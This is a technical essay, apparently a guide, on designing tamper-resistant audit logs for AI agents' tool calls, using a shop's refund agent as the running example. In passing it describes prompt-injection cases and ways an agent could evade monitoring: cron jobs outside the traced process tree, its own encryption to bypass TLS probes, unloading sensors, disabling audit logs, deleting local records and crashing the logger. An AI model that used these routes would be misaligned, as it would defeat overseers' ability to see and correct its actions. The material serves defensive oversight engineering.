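The first stream comes from eBPF probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in common TLS libraries. These capture the agent's exchange with the model as readable text, without a proxy. The second comes from kernel probes, which record events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. AgentSight links the two by following the tree of processes that the agent starts, looking for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and searching those events for file names, addresses or commands from the response. A second language model then reads the combined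 trace and reports anything suspicious. Its report is an opinion, so it shouldn't replace the events in the log.

In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page whose hidden prompt made the agent read the system's password file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence in 521 events, which it merged into 37.

The team measured how much it slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without. Exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling it 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Three runs is a small sample, since the agent may take a different number of steps each time.

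AgentSight's links fail when an action happens much later or in an unrelated process. Suppose an agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the system's scheduler, to run every hour. The process that cron starts isn't a descendant of the agent, and by then the time window has long since closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the link to the files and processes themselves. When its eBPF probes detect a new prompt to the model, they assign it a number. The number passes to any process the agent starts, to any file that process writes, and to any process that later opens or runs the file. It can also pass through network connections.

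In a test of the cron attack, the number linked the script's network connection to the original request. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss this attack. They leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

They did compare the running costs on one machine, averaging five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | +4.5% | +4.5% |
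| Writing code | +2.5% | +8.0% |
| Compiling | +1.7% | +7.7% |

With AgentLoupe running and its numbering turned off, the code compiled 0.1% faster than with no sensor at all. A sensor can't speed up a compiler, so differences of that size are noise. The paper doesn't establish how often the numbers spread to unrelated actions or fail to reach related ones, and it tests the tracing on only two cases. Very large messages may be incomplete in AgentLoupe's log, but they are marked as incomplete.

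Both systems also depend on probes in known TLS libraries. *Connection Escrow* (2026), which uses similar probes, warns that an agent can bypass them by bringing its own encryption code. The kernel control that *Connection Escrow* has over the connection still works in that case, so the record that a process contacted the payment service is more reliable than the record of what it sent. These tools also focus on the agent's exchange with the model, so for order 4471 the log would probably show the model's request for an 80-dollar refund and then a connection to the payment service, but not the payment request itself.

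An agent with administrator rights on the machine can unload the sensor. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another eBPF monitor, explicitly assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has no kernel-level privileges. A kernel sensor also adds a few percent to running time and requires staff who can interpret thousands of low-level events. The benefits don't justify this overhead for an agent that can only look up an order, refund it and write to the customer.

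### The log of the service that receives the call

The payment service records the refund because it has to keep accounts. It is the only one of the five positions that can confirm that the refund went through. A hook can at best record that the service returned a success response.

The service's log contains nothing about the conversation, and it may not show that an agent was involved. Surapani and colleagues note that a service can often identify only the holder of the credential. If the support staff and the agent use the same payment key, their refunds look identical in the log. Giving the agent its own key takes a few minutes and distinguishes its refunds from the staff's.

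Neither the agent nor the shop can normally turn off a payment provider's records. With other services, such as a cloud database, the customer often controls the audit settings, so an agent with an administrator's credentials might disable the log before doing anything else. The shop also depends on the provider for what the log contains and how long it is kept. The log can have gaps that the provider's customers don't know about, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot audit log.

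Using the service's log adds no delay, since the service writes it anyway, but someone has to export it and interpret it alongside the shop's own log. The service can also record only the calls it receives. For example, the payment provider has no record that the agent looked up order 4471 in the shop's database, or that it looked up forty other orders first.

### What the word "middleware" leaves open

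Splunk uses "middleware" for its component inside the agent's process, and *GatewayBench* uses it for gateways that can run as separate services. Both kinds might write the same log entry for the refund, so a vendor's statement that its middleware logs every tool call doesn't show whether the logging runs outside the agent's process.

If someone gives the support agent a shell, the agent may be able to remove a hook or use the payment key to bypass it. If the logger is instead a gateway on another machine where the agent has no login, the agent can't edit the logger or its records. If only the gateway has the payment key, the agent also has to issue refunds through the gateway, which logs them, because the payment service rejects requests without the key.

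This protection comes from the separate machine and separate credentials, so calling something a gateway doesn't guarantee it. A gateway on the agent's own machine, under the same user account, is hardly safer than a hook. The simplest gateway setup in *guardscope* leaves outgoing traffic unrestricted, another adds a network rule that blocks traffic by default, and a third routes every tool server through the gateway. A buyer should ask where the interception code runs, who can change it, and where the credentials for the real action are.

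Intercepting calls at a single point is rarely enough. Surapani and colleagues discuss an email that an agent sends because of a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation. A gateway at the email service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, just as it might for a legitimate request. A control in the harness can have the context to detect the problem, but it misses calls that take another route. For logging, it is sensible to combine a hook that records the context with a second logger, further out, that the agent can't reach. Both should store the same identifier for each call.

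A customer whose agents run on a vendor's platform has fewer options, because it can't install a kernel sensor or patch the harness. Surapani and colleagues looked at Amazon Bedrock Agents, where Amazon manages the audit log. That log can attribute each call to the agent's service role but not to the person who asked for it. However, the actions can run in functions the customer owns. A shop, for example, could put its logger in the function that issues refunds and write each entry to storage the agent's role can't access.

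| Deployment | Main record | Second record | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fixed tool list, such as the refund agent | Gateway on another machine | Hook in the harness, for the conversation and the call identifier | Only the gateway has the payment key, and the agent has no login there | The gateway's log doesn't show why the agent acted |
| Coding agent with a shell | Kernel sensor, plus a decrypting proxy that all outgoing traffic must use | Hook in the harness, for the model's messages and commands | The agent has no administrator rights, and the records are stored on another machine | Many events are hard to interpret or to link to a request |
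| Agent hosted by a vendor | Logger in the customer's own functions or gateway, wherever the vendor's platform calls them | The vendor's log and the receiving service's log | The agent has its own credentials, and the customer can export both logs | For tools that the vendor runs, the customer can't record the call itself |

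## Writing the record before, during or after the call

A logger at the right interception point can still lose a record if it crashes before storing it. The wrapper `run_tool` appends one entry before the refund and one after, but the pseudocode doesn't show whether `append` waits until the entry is in storage. In synchronous logging, the call or its response waits until the logger has stored the record. In asynchronous logging, the logger queues the record and stores it later, often after the response has gone back to the agent.

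When a program writes a record to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. A record in that memory survives a crash of the program but not a power cut. For the record to survive both, the logger has to tell the operating system to force the data onto the disk (on Linux, by calling `fsync`) and wait for it to finish.

### Three orders of events

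A logger can arrange its work around the refund on order 4471 in three ways:

- Intent first: store an intent record, pay the refund, store an outcome record, return the result to the agent.
- Store, then respond: pay the refund, store one record, return the result.
- Respond, then store: pay the refund, return the result, store the record in the background.

An intent record is an entry that the logger writes before the call, and the outcome record is its partner, written when the result is known. For the refund they could look like this:

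```
{"type": "intent", "call_id": "call_17", "time": "14:03:07.120",
 "tool": "issue_refund", "order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80,
 "idempotency_key": "refund-4471-1"}

{"type": "outcome", "call_id": "call_17", "time": "14:03:07.910",
 "result": "succeeded", "refund": "rf_5518"}
```

The table shows what is left if the process crashes at different moments, assuming any intent record is already in storage.

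| Moment of the crash | Intent first | Store, then respond | Respond, then store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refund request goes out | Intent record, no refund | No record, no refund | No record, no refund |
| After the refund, before the next step | Intent record, refund paid | No record, refund paid | No record, refund paid |
| After storing the result, before responding | Both records, refund paid, agent not told | One record, refund paid, agent not told | Does not arise |
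| After responding | Both records | One record | No record if the background write hasn't finished |

Only the intent-first order leaves a trace of every refund. The other two can leave a payment out of the shop's log. With "store, then respond", this can happen only in the short time between the payment and the write. "Respond, then store" lengthens that time by however long the record waits in the queue, and by then the agent may have told the customer that the money is on its way.

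The intent-first order has a drawback too. A crash just before the refund and a crash just after it leave the same log, an intent without an outcome, although the customer has the 80 dollars only in the second case.

That is still much better than having no entry. *Auditable Agents* points out that measuring how much of a run the log covers isn't enough to tell whether a step never happened or happened unrecorded. It suggests that logs may need explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase, and treats this as an open problem. Intent and outcome records serve as such markers for a single call. The paper also finds that current traces rarely show retries as separate phases, so if `issue_refund` resends its payment request after a timeout, the code that sends it should write a new intent record for each attempt.

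### Why the refund and its record can't be atomic

Ideally the refund and its record would be atomic, meaning that either both happen or neither does. A database can guarantee this for its own data. If the agent's action is to mark order 4471 as "refunded" in the shop's database, the code can write the log entry in the same transaction, and the database will keep both changes or discard both.

The payment service is outside that transaction. The shop's program has to finish either the refund or the write first, and a crash in between leaves a refund without a record or a record without a refund, depending on the order. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, because the program can also crash before the last one. Even without a crash, the network can lose the payment service's reply, and the harness then gets only a timeout, which doesn't show whether the money moved.

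The shop can still find out afterwards by asking the payment service whether a refund with this reference exists, which is another reason to put the call identifier in the service's reference field. Or, if it attached an idempotency key (an identifier for the request) the first time, it can resend the request with the same key. A service that supports such keys carries out the request once and returns the saved result for any repeat.

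Querying the service changes nothing, whereas resending the request pays the refund if the earlier attempt never arrived. Resending is therefore right only if the shop still wants to give the refund. Services also tend to delete the keys that identify repeated requests after some time, so a program that resends a week-old request might pay the refund twice.

The key has to be in the intent record, because a program that restarts can't repeat a key it no longer knows. It also shouldn't be derived from the tool call's identifier alone. After a restart, the model may well ask for the same refund again in a new tool call, `call_18`. A key made from that identifier would look new to the payment service, and the customer would get 160 dollars. The harness can avoid this by naming the key after the refund itself, as in `refund-4471-1`, and by resolving open intents before it lets the agent continue:

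```
on restart, for each intent without an outcome:
    refund = payment_api.find(reference = intent.call_id)
    if refund exists:
        store(outcome, intent.call_id, refund.status, learned_by = "query")
    else if the request could still be on its way:
        check again later
    else:
        store(outcome, intent.call_id, "not found", learned_by = "query")
```

The middle branch matters because a request can reach the payment service after the query does. The `learned_by` field shows later readers that the logger didn't capture this result as it happened.

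Some services offer neither queries nor keys. If the agent hands an email to a simple mail server and the connection breaks, asking the recipient may be the only way to find out whether the message went out. The middleware should then record the outcome as "unknown". Automatically recording "failed" would be a guess, and the agent might send the email again because of it.

### How background work gets lost

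Web frameworks have built-in ways to run code after the response, and their documentation often uses logging as an example. Suppose the shop's gateway is written with FastAPI, a Python framework. The developer passes the logging function to a `BackgroundTasks` object, and FastAPI calls the function after returning the response. FastAPI's *Background Tasks* page demonstrates this with functions that write to `log.txt`.

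FastAPI's background tasks come from Starlette, the framework it is built on. According to Starlette's *Background*, the tasks run in order in the application's process after the response is sent. If one task raises an exception, the tasks after it don't run. If the gateway queues a receipt email before the log entry and the mail server rejects the email, the refund isn't logged.

An error while handling the request can have the same effect. Starlette attaches background tasks to a response, and if the gateway pays the refund but then fails while formatting the reply, there may be no response to attach them to. In GitHub's *Sometimes backgroundtasks are skipped*, a user shares a replacement for the feature and says one advantage is that it can run even if the main request raises an exception.

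The word "task" may also make the feature sound safer than it is. In *Background Tasks and Offloading*, jaeyoung0509 warns that `BackgroundTasks` is easily confused with a durable queue and recommends a real queue for any work that must not be lost or needs retries. FastAPI's page also mentions such tools, but for heavy computation, and doesn't discuss what happens to a task when the process dies.

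#### Serverless functions

On a serverless platform, the provider starts the shop's code when a request comes in and may stop it once the response is sent, before a background write has finished. Whether the write finishes can depend on what the function returns. The code sample in Google Cloud's *Cloud Function Concepts* shows that if a JavaScript function returns an ordinary value, its background tasks stop immediately, but if it returns a promise (an object that represents work still in progress), the platform waits for that work.

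Several platforms have a function named `waitUntil`, which takes a promise and keeps the code running after the response until the promise finishes or a time limit is reached. On Cloudflare Workers, the limit is 30 seconds after the response or after the client disconnects, and all `waitUntil` calls in one request share it. When time runs out, Cloudflare cancels any unfinished promises and logs a warning. Background work that is neither awaited nor passed to `waitUntil` can disappear without a warning. Cloudflare's *Context (ctx)* lists the possible results as "dropping logs, leaving writes unfinished, or failing silently".

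Cloudflare recommends other tools for logs. One is a Tail Worker, a separate program that can still write the log entry if the main one ends in an uncaught exception. For work that may not finish in time, Cloudflare suggests a queue with reliable delivery and automatic retries.

Vercel, another hosting company, gives promises in `waitUntil` the same time limit as the function that created them, according to its *Functions API Reference*. If the refund call uses most of that time, little is left for the log. Developers can also set a function to end as soon as the client disconnects. Vercel warns that any work outside `waitUntil` or a similar wrapper is then lost, so a customer who closes the chat window just after the refund could accidentally erase its record.

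When Vercel is about to remove a running instance, for example because traffic has dropped, the code gets up to 500 milliseconds to clean up. A Vercel template for Rust describes a grace period of up to 30 seconds for `waitUntil` work at shutdown. A log write that normally takes 20 milliseconds fits within either limit, but one waiting for an unreachable log server doesn't.

Next.js, a web framework that often runs on such platforms, wraps `waitUntil` in a function named `after`. Unlike Starlette's tasks, work scheduled with `after` runs even if the request ended in an error, according to Next.js' *after*. The time limit of the page or endpoint that scheduled the work still applies.

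#### Telemetry libraries and callbacks

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about how software behaves, is a common way to log agents. Its libraries, available for many programming languages, record a span for each operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end times. They can also send ordinary log records. A batch processor holds finished records in memory and sends them in groups to a collector, the server that receives them, so the logging is asynchronous.

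A program that ends normally can empty the queue first. The example Go code in OpenTelemetry's documentation does this by calling a shutdown function, with a comment that the call is there "so that nothing leaks". A program that crashes or that the operating system kills never calls that function.

LangChain's JavaScript library can lose records in a similar way. Many loggers use its callbacks, which are functions that the library calls at events such as the end of a tool call. Since version 0.3 of its core package, released in 2024, the library has by default run callbacks in the background, without waiting for them to finish. On a serverless platform, the agent's process may therefore end before the logger finishes. Setting the environment variable `LANGCHAIN_CALLBACKS_BACKGROUND` to `false` makes the library wait.

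### The audit modes of Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, lets its administrators choose how much a request depends on the log. All management requests go through one API server, which can create an audit event at several stages of each request. The stage `RequestReceived` comes before the server acts, like an intent record, and `ResponseComplete` comes at the end, like an outcome record. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three modes:

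| Mode | Does the request wait for the log? | What happens if logging fails? |
|---|---|---|
| `batch` | No, the server buffers events and sends them in groups | The request goes ahead, and events may be lost |
| `blocking` | Yes, the response waits for each event | The request goes ahead |
| `blocking-strict` | Yes, the response waits for each event | The request fails if the error occurs at `RequestReceived` |

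Comments in Kubernetes' *audit.go* confirm that `blocking` makes the server wait for the write before it responds to a request. The documentation implies that the request goes ahead even if the write fails, because it defines `blocking-strict` as differing only in that the request then fails. A system can therefore log synchronously, as `blocking` does, and still be fail-open rather than fail-closed, which would mean refusing any action it can't record. Kubernetes defaults to `blocking` when it logs to a file and to `batch` when it sends events to a remote service.

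The strict rule in `blocking-strict` applies only at the `RequestReceived` stage, but the sample policy in the documentation tells the server not to create any events at that stage, presumably to halve the size of the log. If an administrator copies that policy and switches on `blocking-strict`, requests would probably still go ahead when the log fails, as they do under `blocking`.

A failure at `ResponseComplete` doesn't cause the request to fail even in strict mode. By then the server has already carried it out.

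### What a crash and an outage cost

The number of records lost to asynchronous logging depends on the settings, whose defaults vary between products and even between versions. Suppose the shop's agents handle about 200 conversations at once, each with one tool call every 20 seconds. At two records per call, they produce about 20 records a second.

For spans, OpenTelemetry's *Struct BatchSpanProcessorOptions* gives a delay of 5,000 milliseconds between exports, a queue of 2,048 and batches of at most 512. *batch_span_processor.go*, in OpenTelemetry's Go library, has the same values. At 20 records a second, the timer triggers each export, because a batch of 512 would take over 25 seconds to fill. A crash loses the records collected since the last export, which is at most about 5 × 20 = 100 and averages 50 if crashes happen at random times.

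The standard sets a shorter delay of 1,000 milliseconds for log records, which cuts the maximum loss to 20 records. The Python library wrongly used 5,000 milliseconds for logs as well until Manvi2402 (2026) corrected it in *Fix BatchLogRecordProcessor default schedule_delay_millis to 1000ms per OTel spec*. The project accepted the change in April 2026, so a team using an older version can lose up to five times as many log records as the standard implies.

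If the collector is down, nothing leaves the queue, and it fills after 2,048 ÷ 20 ≈ 102 seconds. After that, the processor drops new records. The Go library's `BlockOnQueueFull` option makes the application wait instead. Records may also be lost before the queue is full, because an export attempt times out after 30 seconds by default, and whether the batch is kept for a retry depends on the exporter.

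Kubernetes' `batch` mode has a larger buffer and waits longer. By default, it sends a group when 400 events are waiting or 30 seconds have passed. At 20 events a second, it reaches the 400-event limit first, after 20 seconds.

| Defaults, at 20 records a second | Longest wait | Most records lost in a crash | Average | Queue full after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry, spans | 5 s | 100 | 50 | 102 s |
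| OpenTelemetry, log records | 1 s | 20 | 10 | 102 s |
| Kubernetes, `batch` mode to a remote service | 20 s | 400 | 200 | 500 s |

These are slight underestimates, because a crash also loses whatever the program is sending at that moment.

In Kubernetes' example of choosing a buffer size, a server that produces 200 events a second, with a log service that takes up to 5 seconds to write them, needs room for 1,000 events. A buffer sized this way handles a slow log service but would fill up during a long outage. To get through a ten-minute outage at 20 records a second, the shop would need room for 12,000 records, and a crash during the outage would lose every record in the buffer.

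The drawback of synchronous logging is that it delays each call. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS, which comes to 8.3 seconds over 1,000 calls. The true total would be somewhat higher because a few calls took much longer than the median. They put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so the same 1,000 calls would involve between 17 minutes and more than 8 hours of waiting for the model. Even if every response took only 1 second, logging would add less than 1% to that wait.

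*Auditable Agents* cites that figure for checking calls "with tamper-evident records", but the steps listed for the figure don't include storing the record. A team should measure how long its own storage takes, including the forced write to disk.

### Which records go missing

At twenty records a second, the shop writes 1,728,000 records a day. If the process crashes once a day and loses 50 of them, the shop loses about one record in 35,000, which is negligible for most purposes, such as counting refunds per week.

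This calculation assumes that crashes are unrelated to what the agent is doing, but some actions cause crashes. A coding agent might run a command that uses up the machine's memory, stops the harness or restarts the computer. If the process stops *d* seconds after an action, and the processor sends its records every 5 seconds, the record of that action is lost with probability (5 − *d*)/5. An action that stops the process after 1 second loses its record 80% of the time, and one that stops it immediately always loses its record. The record of an action a minute earlier would already have been sent. An investigator may therefore find earlier actions in the log but not the one that caused the crash.

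"Store, then respond" also loses the record if the process dies during the action, because the write comes afterward. The intent-first order stores the command before running it. This helps only if the command can't destroy the storage, so the intent record of a command that might wipe the disk should be on another machine.

Other losses also tend to happen when the log matters most. A network fault that cuts off the payment service may cut off the collector too, so records may go missing just when refund requests are failing and the agent is most likely to misreport them. A runaway agent that repeats the same call thousands of times can fill a queue, and so can an attacker who deliberately floods the logger. More simply, an attacker who can crash the harness can get the refund paid and then crash the process before the next export.

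### Why a late record can't stop an action

A record written after the refund can help the shop correct it but can't prevent it. Yuan and colleagues make this point about observability platforms, which record a tool call only after an attempt to execute it. To stop the call, a program has to hold it before it executes, as AEGIS does.

A late log also slows the shop's response to an ongoing problem. *Auditable Agents* defines audit detection latency as the time between a violation and the moment someone or something determines that it happened. Suppose the agent gets stuck in a loop and issues an 80-dollar refund every second, while an alarm monitors the log. With a 5-second export delay, the agent can issue up to five more refunds, or 400 dollars, before the alarm receives the first record.

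Delayed log writes can break rules that depend on earlier actions, such as "at most one refund per order". A program that enforces this rule has to check whether the order already has a refund. If it checks the log while the entry for the first refund is still in a queue, it finds nothing and allows another payment. The program can prevent this by checking for intent records, which are stored before the call, instead of completed refunds. It has to check for an earlier intent and write the new one in a single database transaction, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find nothing.

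An intent record doesn't block anything by itself either, but it gives the shop a place to add a check before the payment, which a logger that runs only afterward does not.

### The case for asynchronous logging

Delay is a weak argument against synchronous logging to a local disk, but a stronger one when the log is across a network. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* estimates 62 milliseconds for a remote proxy. If writing a record takes that long, recording both the intent and the outcome adds 124 milliseconds per call. A coding agent that makes 1,000 calls would wait about two extra minutes.

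A better argument is that if every call has to wait for the log server, the agent can't work when that server is down. A server that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. During those minutes, a strictly synchronous, fail-closed agent couldn't even tell a customer where a parcel is, because it couldn't log the lookup. If the records are only used to measure performance or debug prompts, losing a few is clearly better than stopping the agent.

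Many shops can avoid choosing between the two by writing the record to durable storage nearby and shipping it to the main log later:

```
function run_tool(call):
    append_and_sync(local_file, intent(call))      # waits for the disk
    result = tools[call.name](call.arguments)
    append_and_sync(local_file, outcome(call, result))
    return result

# a separate program that runs all the time
function ship():
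    for each record after the last confirmed one in local_file:
        send(record, main_log) and wait for confirmation
```

The call waits for a local disk but not for the network, and records already in the file survive if the harness crashes. If the main log goes down, the file keeps growing. At 20 records a second and 2 kilobytes a record, that adds 144 megabytes an hour, which most servers can spare. An in-memory queue of 2,048 records would fill in under two minutes at the same rate. The shipping program may send a record twice if it crashes before noting the confirmation, so the main log should discard duplicates. Each record needs its own identifier for this, because the intent and the outcome share a `call_id`.

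Serverless platforms often have no lasting local disk, but a queue service can take its place. In an example from Cloudflare's guide to its queues, the Worker responds only after the queue has accepted the log entry. Another function processes the queued entries later. In *Asynchronous foundations*, Copes gives the rule "Store first, defer second" for such designs. He contrasts a queue, which stores the message and retries after a failure, with `waitUntil`, where nothing retries a failed call.

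Until a record has been shipped to the main log, the local file is the only copy. It is lost if the disk fails, and an agent with a shell on the same machine might be able to delete it. Running the gateway on a separate machine avoids the risk of deletion by the agent. For an action like a large refund, the logger can wait for the main log to confirm the intent record, and use the faster local write for everything else.

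### When the record can't be stored

Every design needs a rule for what to do when the write fails, even one that logs to a local file, because disks fill up. A fail-open system carries out the action anyway, so an attacker who breaks the logger can act unrecorded. A fail-closed system refuses the action, which means breaking the logger is enough to stop the shop's refunds.

Some platforms let a whole program fail open. Cloudflare's `passThroughOnException` forwards a request to the server behind a Worker if the Worker's code throws an uncaught exception. This is convenient for a website, but if the Worker is the shop's logging gateway, a bug in the logging code could send the refund request straight to the tool server without a record. The payment would go through, and nobody would notice the gap unless they compared the log with the payment service's records.

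The choice doesn't have to be the same for all tools. The main question is whether the shop can undo the action:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | If the intent record can't be stored |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the delivery status of order 4471 | There is nothing to undo | Go ahead and count the missing record |
| Add an internal note to the order | Yes | Go ahead and count the missing record |
| Refund 80 dollars | Only if the customer pays it back | Refuse, and try again later or pass the case to a person |
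| Email the customer | No | Refuse, and try again later |
| Export a list of customers | No, because someone may already have copied it | Refuse |
| Freeze an account that a thief is using | Yes | Go ahead and alert a person |

Looking up one delivery status is harmless, but a read that discloses personal data can't be undone, so the export belongs with the refunds. The harm caused by waiting also matters. Even if unfreezing the account were slow and awkward, refusing to freeze it because the log is full would leave the thief in control.

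Refusing the refund does little harm by comparison. The customer waits a few minutes longer, and the agent can tell them so if the harness returns a clear message such as "refund not attempted, logging unavailable". When the system fails open, it should at least count the records it couldn't store. Kubernetes counts the audit events it drops because of an export error, and administrators can set an alarm on that count.

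Failing closed works only for the intent record. By the time the harness writes the outcome record, the customer already has the money, so the harness can no longer block the refund. If that write fails, the harness should leave the intent open for the recovery program and stop the agent from starting further irreversible actions until the log works again. It should still return the real result of the refund, because if it reported the logging failure as a failed tool call, the agent would probably try the refund again.

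## What to store and how to protect it from change

Even if a logger stores every refund on time, the log can still be useless to the shop if the records lack the field needed to settle a dispute or if someone has since changed them.

### A full record of the refund

Suppose the shop requires a staff member to approve any refund over 50 dollars. After joining the intent and outcome records, its entry for order 4471 might look like this:

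```
{"seq": 3, "writer": "refund-gateway",
 "agent": "support-agent", "agent_version": "2.3.0",
 "on_behalf_of": "customer-8812",
 "run_id": "run_5d1c", "call_id": "call_17",
 "tool": "issue_refund", "environment": "production",
 "proposed": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_usd": 80,
              "reason": "parcel lost"},
 "executed": {"payment": "pay_9302", "amount": 8000, "currency": "usd"},
 "policy": {"rule": "refund-over-50", "version": 7,
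            "decision": "needs approval"},
 "approval": {"decision": "approved", "by": "staff-31",
              "shown": "Refund 80 dollars on order 4471?",
              "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:51.300Z"},
 "started": "2026-10-05T14:03:07.120Z",
 "finished": "2026-10-05T14:03:07.910Z",
 "result": {"status": "succeeded", "refund": "rf_5518"}}
```

The gateway that writes this record also holds the payment key and sends the payment request, so it can store both the call the model proposed and the request that went out. The two can differ, for instance when the shop's code fills in the order number. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logger for agents that also records the two separately. Its records have eight parts: the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, the action as executed, its effects, the sources the agent had read,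 the versions of the code involved, and, if one agent delegated to another, who asked whom.

The shop's record has nothing about sources. If an instruction planted in an email caused the refund, a fingerprint of that email would help an investigator find other refunds it influenced. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a contract that forbids customers to log it. The `reason` above stays in the record because it is an argument of the tool call.

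A single "user" field can't show who was responsible. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool, because each can have different authority. If a triage agent passed the complaint to the refund agent, the record should also name the triage agent and the call that delegated the task. Otherwise an investigator can see only which agent made the payment. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with 12 required fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the time and the outcome. None of the 12 identifies the person the agent acted for, so a shop that adopts the format has to add that field.

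The approval needs similar care, because any program with write access could produce the text `"by": "staff-31"`. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. They also store the prompt the approver saw, which lets a reviewer detect, for example, that the screen showed 8 dollars when the agent requested 80.

Fixed field names make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy decision. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned only the right record. They wrote the incident and the queries themselves, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

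### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

*Auditable Agents* calculates fidelity by finding the share of needed fields that the log contains for each recorded action, then averaging these shares. If the shop needs four fields to reconstruct a refund, and its log contains all four for one refund but only three for another, the log's fidelity is (4/4 + 3/4) / 2 = 87.5%.

The needed fields here are only those that reconstruct an action's outward effect. You can work out that 80 dollars went to a customer without seeing the approval, so a log without approvals can reach 100% fidelity and still be useless for checking the shop's rule. The paper covers this case with a separate proposition. Checking a rule against a log has three possible verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the log. Let *F* be the set of fields the rule requires,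 and *S* the steps whose records could help decide it. If some field in *F* can't be recovered from the record of any step in *S*, the rule is undecidable.

A verdict requires every field in *F*, and one is missing from all the relevant records. More records in the same format wouldn't supply it. For example, a shop that logs a million refunds without an approval field can't show that it approved any of the large ones.

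| Amount in the record | Approval in the record | Was the rule followed? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dollars | Not needed | Yes |
| 80 dollars | Approved before payment | Yes |
| 80 dollars | Explicitly "none" | No |
| 80 dollars | The format has no such field | Undecidable |
| Only a hash of the amount | Explicitly "none" | Undecidable |

The required fields depend on the case. A checker can clear the 30-dollar refund in the first row without looking for an approval. When there is no approval, the logger should write "none", because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the logger failed to capture the approval.

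The proposition can rule out a log format, but a format that meets its condition may still not record enough to decide a rule. For example, a log could contain the amount of one refund and the approval of another. Every required field would be present, but no one could tell which refund the staff member had approved. The approval record therefore also needs the `call_id`. When choosing fields, a team should write down the rules it will have to check and test whether sample records are enough to decide each one.

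### Full content, redaction or a hash

If the shop logged everything, it could answer the most questions later, but the log would also hold customers' messages and personal details, along with any passwords or keys in the agent's tool results. The shop would then have a second database to protect, usually one that more people can read than the first.

Redaction removes sensitive data before storage. Halo-record, an open-source Python logger by Brian Kuan, finds this data by matching patterns typical of secrets and personal data, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Pattern matching works well for card numbers and email addresses but would probably miss a sentence like "leave it with Anna next door, she's home after her chemotherapy". It can also remove too much, such as an order number that looks like a phone number.

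A tool with a fixed schema allows a more reliable method, because the shop can decide in advance how to treat each field:

| Data | How to store it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order number, amount, status, times | In plain form | Rules and comparisons with other logs need them |
| Customer's identity | Internal customer number | Staff can look up the name if they need it |
| Customer's message and other free text | Encrypted, in a separate store | Patterns can't reliably find personal details |
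| Payment key | Not at all | Anyone who reads it could issue refunds |

Another option is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the content. The same content always gives the same hash, and finding different content with that hash is practically impossible, so someone who later produces the original can prove that it hasn't changed. Sharif's format records a tool call's arguments only as a hash. Its records can't include raw inputs or outputs, and anyone who needs those must keep them in a separate system.

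A program can't compare a hash with 50, so it can't tell whether an unapproved refund broke the approval rule unless the separate system still has the amount. The shop could store a plain field such as `"over_50": true` instead, but a later reader would have to trust the code that computed it.

The other drawback is that a hash protects little if people can guess the content. An attacker can hash every likely value and look for a match. Sharif describes a hash of an action's full content as irreversible, which is true of SHA-256 itself but doesn't prevent this attack. Suppose the arguments are a four-digit order number and a whole-dollar amount up to 500. That gives 10,000 × 500 = 5 million combinations, which a laptop computing a million hashes per second can test in five seconds. Dates of birth and phone numbers are also easy to guess.

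A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can test guesses. Equal values still produce equal hashes, so a reader can tell that two refunds went to the same person, but not who. Adding a new random value to each record before hashing hides the match too, provided the shop stores that value with the protected content and not next to the hash.

Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the full content and logs a hash of the unencrypted version. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that an auditor who checks such a record without the decryption key learns nothing about its content. That seems too strong for a short, predictable event, since the auditor can read the tool name and time and could test guesses at the rest against the hash.

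### Storage that the agent can't reach

The first line of defence is to keep the log on a separate machine or in a separate cloud account, where the agent has no login. Cryptography is the second. The gateway should have a credential that can add records but not change or delete them, and the people who can delete old records should not be the people who run the agent. With append-only storage, the storage service itself blocks edits. Some services also offer write-once storage, where even an administrator can't delete a record before a set date.

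*HardLog* (2022), which describes a system for protecting the logs of company computers, reports that sending each record to safe storage off the machine immediately slows the machine prohibitively, while sending batches every few tens of seconds gives an attacker time to alter the records. This problem arises with security logs of low-level system events, which can arrive by the thousand. A shop that produces 20 records a second can send each one immediately without a prohibitive slowdown.

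*Auditable Agents* ranks the integrity of logs on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. This ranking is a rough guide at best, because it doesn't account for where the log and the signing key are stored. A signed log has the top rank even if both are on the agent's machine, where an agent with shell access could rewrite and re-sign it. An append-only log in another company's account ranks two levels lower but would be much harder for the agent to change.

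### A chain of five records

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before:

```
prev(n) = H(record n−1)
```

Here `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `record n−1` includes its own `prev` field, so the latest hash depends on the whole log. Both sides have to turn a record into the same bytes before hashing it. If one program writes the amount as `80` and another as `80.0`, the hashes differ even without tampering. Sharif's format therefore prescribes a standard way of writing JSON, and Agent Flight Recorder uses a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order.

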